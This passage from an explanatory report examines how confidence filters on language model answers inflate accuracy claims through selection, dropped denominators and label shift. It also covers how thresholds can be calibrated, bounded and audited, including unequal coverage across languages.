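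Filtering adds to the problem by leaving fewer answers per model. It also makes models with small Extensive groups the most likely to rank first, because their scores vary most. If 15 models had 30 answers each, the other 16 had 300, and all had a true accuracy of 80%, the top-ranked model would almost always be one of the 15.

In the mathematics experiment, one method's early advantage disappeared on new problems. The researcher compared taking the most common answer among Qwen's four attempts with having a verifier pick one. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that in a trial on 16 problems, the most common answer was right 10 times and the verifier's choice 6 times, a difference of 25 percentage points. On the 100 new problems, both methods got 62 right.

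In the bacterial study, 22 models rated their knowledge of the species, so Münch and colleagues could choose the best model for each trait from up to 22. If each model had a true accuracy of 80% and was tested on 30 species, the best of 22 would score 12.7 points too high on average, again assuming independent errors. The excess would be only a few points for models with hundreds of labelled species in their Extensive groups. Münch and colleagues describe the minimum of 30 labelled species per group as a rule for analysing trends. In the main text, they don't say whether it also applied when they chose the best models, or mention a separate set of species for measuring the chosen models' accuracy. If the figures after filtering describe the chosen models, some of the gain is probably luck.

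Choosing the cut-off has the same effect when a researcher tries ten confidence levels and reports the one with the highest filtered accuracy. The mathematics experiment avoided this by fixing the 50% and 75% levels before scoring.

### Answers that leave the count

An accuracy figure also rises when difficult cases drop out of the denominator, the number of answers it divides by. Suppose that two models give identical answers about 1,000 species:

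- 510 right on the 600 easiest species (85%)
- 130 right on the next 200 (65%)
- 110 right on the 200 hardest (55%)

Both models are right on 750 of the 1,000 species, or 75%. If one rates the 200 hardest species NA and the analysis excludes them, its accuracy is 640 of 800, or 80%. If the other rates the 400 hardest NA, its accuracy is 510 of 600, or 85%. A reader who sees only 80% and 85% will think the second model knows more.

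Münch and colleagues excluded species rated NA, which makes average accuracy over the three remaining groups higher than accuracy on all species. The exclusion does not necessarily exaggerate the rise in accuracy from Limited to Extensive. If a model rates its hardest species NA instead of Limited, accuracy in the Limited group goes up and the rise looks smaller.

Missing answers can also reduce the denominator. The trait prompt requires a choice for every trait, but the settings shown on MicrobeLLM make every trait optional, and the software accepts replies that omit some. Münch and colleagues discarded any case where the model's answer or the database's label was missing. If a model left out a trait for a species, that species therefore did not count toward its score for the trait, rather than counting as a wrong answer. The main text does not report how often this happened. It may have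 been rare, since the prompt shows the required format in full.

The literature check of 45 new bacterial labels also has a small denominator, since only 26 labels in the Extensive tier had clear results. Of these, 21 were supported, with an interval of about 62% to 91%. That interval covers only chance variation among labels with clear results in the literature.

The main text does not report how many of the other 19 assignments were unclear and how many belonged to other tiers. If all 19 were unclear cases from the Extensive tier, the share of correct labels in the sample could range from 21 of 45 (47%) to 40 of 45 (89%). The lower end is unlikely because it requires every unclear label to be wrong. But unclear cases are probably wrong more often than clear ones, since a trait that is unsettled in the literature is hard for a model to learn.

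### From labelled to unlabelled species

Researchers can measure filtered accuracy only on items with known answers, but they usually use a filter to select answers for items whose answers are unknown. In the bacterial study, the filter kept answers for traits that had no label in the database. Labels are rarely missing at random, so these traits may be harder than the labelled ones.

Münch and colleagues found that species with fewer Google results had more missing labels. Restricting the new assignments to species rated Extensive removes many obscure species, but not the obscure traits of well-known ones. A database may have no biofilm label for a well-known species because nobody has tested whether it forms biofilms or because the published results conflict.

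Suppose a model is right on 90% of well-documented traits and 60% of poorly documented ones, all for species it rates Extensive. If 80% of the labelled traits are well documented, its measured accuracy is 84%. If only 20% of the unlabelled traits are well documented, its accuracy on the unlabelled set is 66%. The larger batch in the study had 1,382 new labels. In a batch of that size, a curator who relied on the measured accuracy would expect about 220 errors but get about 470.

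Missing labels could also be easier to predict than average. Few researchers would publish a finding that a common gut bacterium doesn't cause disease in plants, so a database may lack that label even though the answer is obvious. Some labels are missing only because no curator has entered them yet. In the larger set of 15,256 species, 6.8% of the Gram-staining labels and over 20% of the spore-formation labels were missing, and the reasons probably differ between traits.

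The researchers did compare the accuracy of grok-3-mini, which produced the 1,382 labels, on the two sets of species, and they present its results as consistent across traits. This is useful evidence that accuracy carries over to species with sparser records. But the comparison covered only answers about labeled traits, so it can't show how accurate the model is on unlabeled ones. The literature check tests this directly, though with only 26 clear results.

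Even if balanced accuracy were exactly the same for unlabelled species, it would not be the probability that a new label is right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unlabelled species cause disease in animals, and the model has a recall of 82% for both harmful and harmless species.

| | Labelled TRUE | Labelled FALSE |
|---|---|---|
| Cause disease | 82 | 18 |
| Harmless | 162 | 738 |

The model labels 244 species TRUE (pathogenic), but only 82 of these labels (34%) are right, compared with 98% of its FALSE labels. Although its balanced accuracy is 82%, a curator who added all its labels would record about twice as many false pathogens as true ones.

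Münch and colleagues note that most species in the data do not cause disease. But the share of pathogens is probably higher among species rated Extensive, because many bacteria are famous for the diseases they cause. If half of the species were pathogens, 82% of the TRUE labels would be right. The reliability of a new label therefore depends on how common the trait is among the unlabelled species, which nobody knows exactly.

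### When some answers are enough

A filter can still help someone who needs only some of the answers. A curator with time to check a few hundred labels doesn't need an estimate of accuracy on all 15,256 species. If 81% of the filtered labels are right, the curator needs about 1.2 checks for each correct label, compared with about 1.7 if 60% of the unfiltered labels were right. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the filter works because the model's self-ratings reflect its own limits or because the filter keeps easier species.

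The dropped answers can also go to a person. Gong and colleagues propose accepting the most confident predictions about research pitches and sending the uncertain ones to human reviewers. In the mathematics experiment, if a person took the remaining 50 of the 100 problems and solved 95% of them, the combined accuracy would be about 94.5%. That figure could fairly be called the accuracy of the combined system because it would cover all 100 problems.

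Passing the answers a model is unsure about to human reviewers only improves accuracy if the reviewers do better than the model on those answers, which isn't certain for the research pitches. In management research, the best model was right on 59.2% of the pitches, while the majority vote of expert editors and board members was right on 41.6%, not counting ties. If the model were right on 90% of its most confident 30%, it would still be right on 46% of the rest. Experts who were right on only 41.6% of those remaining pitches would lower the combined accuracy. However, the "right" answer here is the journal's tier, and an expert who disagrees with it may be judging the idea correctly.

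How useful a filter is also depends on which answers the user needs. The larger batch of new bacterial labels covers only species that grok-3-mini rated Extensive. It gives curators a manageable list of likely labels to check for well-studied bacteria, but almost nothing for little-known species, because the filter removes most of them.

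## How can a confidence filter be set and reported so that its accuracy claim holds?

A confidence filter should be set and tested on two separate sets of labelled items. The researcher uses the first, the calibration set, to choose the model and the threshold, which is the lowest rating the filter accepts. The researcher then applies both unchanged to the second, the test set, and measures filtered accuracy and coverage. A paper should report these two figures next to the model's accuracy on all test items, so that readers can see how much the filter raised accuracy and how many answers it discarded.

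### A threshold for medical questions

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, followed this procedure with versions of a small open model and multiple-choice medical questions. The models got 57 to 59% right overall, and the target was 75%. For each possible threshold, the researchers calculated the accuracy of the calibration answers with at least that much stated confidence. To keep as many answers as possible, they chose the lowest threshold that reached 75%, then applied it to the test questions.

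| Training rewarded | Threshold | 1,272 calibration questions | 1,273 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers and calibrated confidence | 0.95 | 17 of 21 right (81.0%) | 13 of 18 right (72.2%) |
| Ranking right answers above wrong ones | 1.00 | 30 of 38 right (78.9%) | 30 of 38 right (78.9%) |

(The counts follow from the published percentages.)

A third version, trained only to answer correctly, never reached 75% at any threshold, so the rule gave it no filter at all.

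Luo and colleagues developed the ranking method and conclude that only this method met the target. But the Wilson intervals for the two test results run from 49% to 88% and from 64% to 89%. Both include the 75% target, so the test doesn't show whether either filter meets it. The filters covered only 1.4% and 3.0% of the questions, which would leave a doctor to answer at least 97%.

Choosing the threshold on the test data would have hidden the drop to 72.2%, because a threshold chosen to reach 75% on a set of answers always reaches it on those answers. Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionPivot*, use the test labels to find the largest coverage at which each model's error rate stays within 5%. They call this coverage retrospective and say that a threshold for future requests needs independent calibration. It is useful for comparing models but not for predicting how well a filter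 will perform on new items.

A confidence threshold that only just meets its error target leaves no safety margin, even if it is set on a separate calibration set. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested three commercial interfaces that return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. The task was to identify what a voice assistant's user wanted, from the same 1,000 requests in 51 languages. For each language, they fitted a threshold to a 5% error rate on half of the requests and applied it to the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. The error rate on the other half averaged 5.1 to 5.2% but exceeded 5% in about half of the cases, so these thresholds would not support a promise of "at most 5% errors".

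### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate of the kept answers changes as the threshold falls and coverage grows. If five answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rate is 0% for the top one or two, 33% for the top three, 25% for the top four, and 40% for all five. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average of these five rates, 19.7%. If the three right answers were ranked first, the AURC would be 13%.

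The error rate doesn't always fall as the filter gets stricter. In this example, dropping the fourth answer raises it from 25% to 33%. The curve always ends at the model's overall error rate, so AURC depends on accuracy as well as on the order of the ratings.

Calibration has no effect on the curve, and a better-calibrated model can be worse for filtering. On the question sets closest to the models' training data, Luo and colleagues' calibration-trained model had an expected calibration error of 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the ranking-trained one. But among the most confident 10% of answers, the ranking-trained model was right on 66.0% and the calibration-trained one on 53.5%.

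Comparing two models at the same threshold can mislead, because models use the confidence scale differently. At a threshold of 0.90, Zhuang and colleagues found that one model, Kev 27B, kept 34.1% of its answers and got 93.8% of those right. Another, JEV-27B, kept 47.4% and got 88.9% right. Kev looks more reliable and JEV more productive. When both are held to a 5% error rate, their coverage is almost the same, at 35.2% and 34.8%. (The two comparisons differ slightly in method, since the second averages over 13 types of task and lets each have its own threshold.)

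Comparing models at equal error suits someone who can tolerate a fixed error rate and wants as many answers as possible. A curator who has time to check 300 labels should instead compare models at equal coverage and choose the one with fewer errors.

### Three labels, three operating points

A filter based on the labels Limited, Moderate and Extensive has only three settings that keep any answers: keep all of them, keep those labelled Moderate or Extensive, or keep only those labelled Extensive. In the invented example of 800 answers, these settings gave accuracies of 70%, 76% and 80%.

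| Ratings kept | Right answers | Coverage | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive | 80 of 100 | 12.5% | 80% |
| Extensive and Moderate | 384 of 500 | 62.5% | 76.8% |
| All three | 594 of 800 | 100% | 74.25% |

Someone who needs 78% accuracy has to accept 12.5% coverage, because there is no setting between the first two rows. A cut at 50% coverage would split the tied answers in the Moderate group. Zhuang and colleagues avoid such splits by letting items with equal confidence enter together. Keeping a random 300 of the 400 Moderate answers would also be a fair way to reach 50% coverage, with an expected accuracy of 77%. To compare a three-label filter with another filter at equal coverage, a researcher should set the other filter to 12.5% or 62.5% coverage.

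### What no errors in 100 answers allows

Filtered accuracy on a test set is an estimate, but a promise to users requires an upper limit on the error rate. If a filter's true error rate is r, the probability of seeing no errors in 100 kept answers is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 2.95%. With no errors in 100 kept answers, the upper limit on the true error rate is therefore about 3%, at 95% confidence. With three errors, the limit is 7.6%.

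This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest error rate at which a result this good or better would still happen 5% of the time. In the literature check of the new bacterial labels, five of the 26 clear cases lacked support. If those 26 were a random sample, the bound would be 36%.

Each item is either dropped, kept and right, or kept and wrong. If the threshold is fixed in advance and the items are independent draws from one population, the errors among the kept answers follow an ordinary binomial distribution, even though the filter determines how many answers remain. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves this result, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends it to systems that use a pair of fixed thresholds.

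Only kept answers count towards the error bound, so strict filters need many labelled items. Supporting a claim of at most 5% errors takes 59 kept answers with no errors, which means labelling about 470 items if the filter keeps 12.5% of them. More are needed if several questions concern the same species.

### Trying several thresholds

The bound no longer holds if a researcher calculates it for several thresholds on the same items and reports only the best result, which is partly luck. One solution in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) is to choose the threshold on one set of items and calculate the bound on another, which needs no correction. The other is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% chance that the bound is wrong by the number of thresholds. With no errors in 100 kept answers, the correction raises the bound from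 3.0% to 4.0% for three thresholds and to 6.7% for fifty. For a three-label filter, the increase is small enough that a separate set may not be worth labeling.

Yao and colleagues used a third method, fixed-sequence testing, which starts at the strictest threshold and moves down until one fails. Every test can use the full allowance because the researcher fixes the order in advance and stops at the first failure. For a 5% error rate at 90% confidence, a threshold with no errors passes if it keeps at least 45 calibration answers, whereas a Bonferroni correction for 50 thresholds requires at least 122.

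The weakness of this method is that it starts with the strictest threshold, which keeps the fewest answers. Of the 83 labelled requests per language, at most 26 passed this first threshold, so the procedure failed there and the filter would have kept nothing. In a larger sample with 300 labels per language, the procedure found an acceptable threshold in 63% and 55% of cases for two of the interfaces, but in only 11% for the third.

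### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is another way to set a threshold. It limits the average loss on a new item, using a loss that the researcher defines. Suppose the loss is 1 when the filter keeps a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 2%. With 1,000 calibration items, the method takes the lowest threshold that keeps at most 19 wrong answers, because (19 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is just under 2%. The 1 added to each number accounts for the new item.

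That 2% is a share of all items, including the dropped ones. A filter that kept 38 answers, 19 of them wrong, would meet the limit even though half of its kept answers were errors.

The error rate among kept answers is harder to control, because the standard theorem applies only if a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, show why this condition can fail. For a target of 15%, they count each kept wrong answer as +0.85, each kept right answer as −0.15 and each dropped answer as 0, so the total is zero or less exactly when the error rate is at most 15%. A stricter threshold can raise this total by dropping right answers, since each one then counts as 0 instead of −0.15.

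Lin and Dong therefore require the total, plus a small safety margin, to stay at or below zero at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. This excludes thresholds that pass only because of a lucky run of right answers. With two small open models, the average error rate was 14.3% at 46.2% coverage on questions about a conversation, and 13.8% at 58.7% coverage on medical questions. Coverage was 6 to 7 points higher than with a method that uses Hoeffding's bound. The exact binomial bound is usually tighter than Hoeffding's, so the advantage over a method that uses the binomial bound would probably be smaller.

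Their guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. Limiting the claim in this way is justified, because *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a closely related rule can produce a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target.

Standard conformal guarantees also average over many possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set may be too low. For a single batch such as the 1,382 new bacterial labels, the binomial bound is more suitable because it applies to the threshold the researchers use.

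### When new items differ from the calibration items

All of these guarantees require that the new items come from the same population as the calibration items. In the bacterial study, Münch and colleagues selected a model by comparing models on well-documented species, then used it on poorly characterised ones. Even a strict bound calculated on the well-documented species would not apply to the poorly characterised ones.

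In an earlier, smaller sample, Yao and colleagues fitted a threshold to English requests and applied it to other languages to test what happens when the populations differ. On new requests, the kept English answers had no errors, but the error rate exceeded the 5% target in 12 of the 51 languages and reached 11% in Albanian. With only 67 new requests per language, some of these failures could be due to chance.

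If the unlabelled subjects are more obscure than the labelled ones, the filter will probably make more errors than the bound allows, and the calibration data will not show it. The best remedy is to have people check a random sample of the new answers that the filter keeps. If a sample of 100 from the 1,382 labels contained ten errors, the bound would be about 16%, and it would cover the traits missing from the databases. People can't check answers about traits that nobody has studied, so researchers should limit the claim to traits with known answers.

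Changing the model or prompt also invalidates the bound. One of the three interfaces used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. That name has no version number, so a user might not notice if the model behind it changed.

### What does the self-rating add?

Since a self-rating filter may only be selecting famous subjects, researchers should compare it with a filter that doesn't use the rating. GPT-4 rated 111 species Extensive, so they could compare its accuracy on those species with its accuracy on the 111 species that have the most search results. If GPT-4 is just as accurate on the second group, the self-rating isn't needed.

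The two lists would probably overlap, since GPT-4's ratings followed search counts fairly closely. Suppose each list has 111 species, 80 of them shared, and the model answers one question about each species. If it answers correctly for 28 of the 31 species only on the self-rating list and 25 of the 31 only on the search-count list, the self-rating adds three right answers out of 111, or 2.7 points. That would be weak evidence, because the difference depends on only 62 species.

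Another useful comparison is a filter that keeps an answer if most other models gave the same one. This requires running several models, but it can distinguish between two answers about the same species, which a single rating of the species can't do. However, the filter could keep a wrong answer if most models made the same common mistake.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether their own answers were correct. The comparison scores required no second prompt. They came from the probability the model gave to the answer's text, either averaged per word or for the whole answer. These are the results for Qwen-7B.

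| Confidence signal | Science: error at 50% coverage | Science: coverage at 10% error | Misconceptions: error at 50% coverage | Misconceptions: coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability per word | 36.2% | 0.9% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Probability of whole answer | 14.8% | 33.4% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| Self-check | 12.1% | 46.3% | 35.1% | 0.3% |

With error held at 10%, the self-check covers 46.3% of the science questions, compared with 33.4% for the probability of the whole answer and 0.9% for probability per word. On questions about common misconceptions, the whole-answer score is clearly better than the self-check. It also had fewer errors on the science questions at 80% coverage (23.5%, compared with 27.1%), so the better filter depends on how many answers the user needs.

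Phalod concludes that self-checks are useful only under some conditions, which fits these results. The whole-answer score is also used to select the answers, so some of its advantage in this comparison may come from better answers. The coverages are also retrospective.

### Auditing the dropped answers

To find out whether a filter works, researchers should check random samples of both the kept and the dropped answers, ideally without telling the checkers which answers the filter kept. Checking only the kept answers isn't enough. If 81% of them are right, the filter has helped a lot when only 50% of the dropped answers are right, but it hasn't helped at all when 81% of those are right too.

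Small audits give only rough results. If 81 of 100 kept answers and 76 of 100 dropped ones are right, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 16.

An audit of dropped answers also shows how many of them were correct. In Yao and colleagues' study, gpt-6-luna answered 78% of the English requests correctly, but a threshold of 0.9 kept only 59% of all its answers. The filter passed the other 41% to a person, and more than half of those were correct.

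### One standard, unequal coverage

Two studies from autumn 2026 show that a filter with the same threshold for everyone can still serve some groups much less than others. The main test by Yao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for all languages. With gpt-6-luna, the filter kept 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. When a user asked what time it was, the model identified the request correctly in all three languages, but its probability was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English answer passed.

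Lower accuracy in other languages explains only part of the gap in coverage. Among requests that a model classified correctly in both English and another language, the filter kept the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average across the three interfaces.

When Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, fitted to the same 5% error rate, coverage in English was still 17.3 to 18.9 points above the average of the other languages. Translating the requests into English first reduced the gap to between 6.7 and 13.7 points.

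In the comparison of English with 16 African languages, Grimbly also measured what share of the African-language questions each model could answer without exceeding its English error rate. This share, the coverage, averaged 7.6%. Even with perfect confidence ratings it would have been only 50.8%, because the models were about half as accurate in these languages as in English. Low accuracy and poor ranking therefore each account for about half of the shortfall. Recalibrating the confidence for each language cut the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left coverage almost unchanged, since it didn't alter the order of the answers. The 7.6% is retrospective, and Grimbly notes that a usable filter would need a threshold chosen on separate data.

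Both studies measured confidence mainly by the probability of an option, so the gaps may differ in size for ratings that a model states. Reporting coverage for each language is still useful, because it makes the inequality between languages obvious. In the test with a common threshold of 0.9, the error rate among kept answers was at most 8.2% in any language, so reporting only filtered accuracy would have missed most of that inequality.

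For bacteria, the relevant groups could be traits, phyla (the major branches of the bacterial family tree) or recently described species. A table of coverage and filtered accuracy by group would show whether the filter keeps almost nothing from some groups and whether its errors cluster in a few.

### What a paper should report

- The model version, the prompts and the threshold, with the number of models and thresholds the researchers tried.
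- Which items they used to choose the filter and which to measure it.
- Accuracy on all test items, coverage, filtered accuracy, and accuracy on the dropped answers.
- The number of kept answers and errors, in each true class if the measure is balanced accuracy, and an upper bound on the error rate.
- The risk–coverage curve, or every possible setting if the ratings are labels.
- The accuracy of a comparison filter at the same coverage.
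- Coverage and filtered accuracy for each important subgroup.
- How the new items differ from the test items, and the results of any random check on them.
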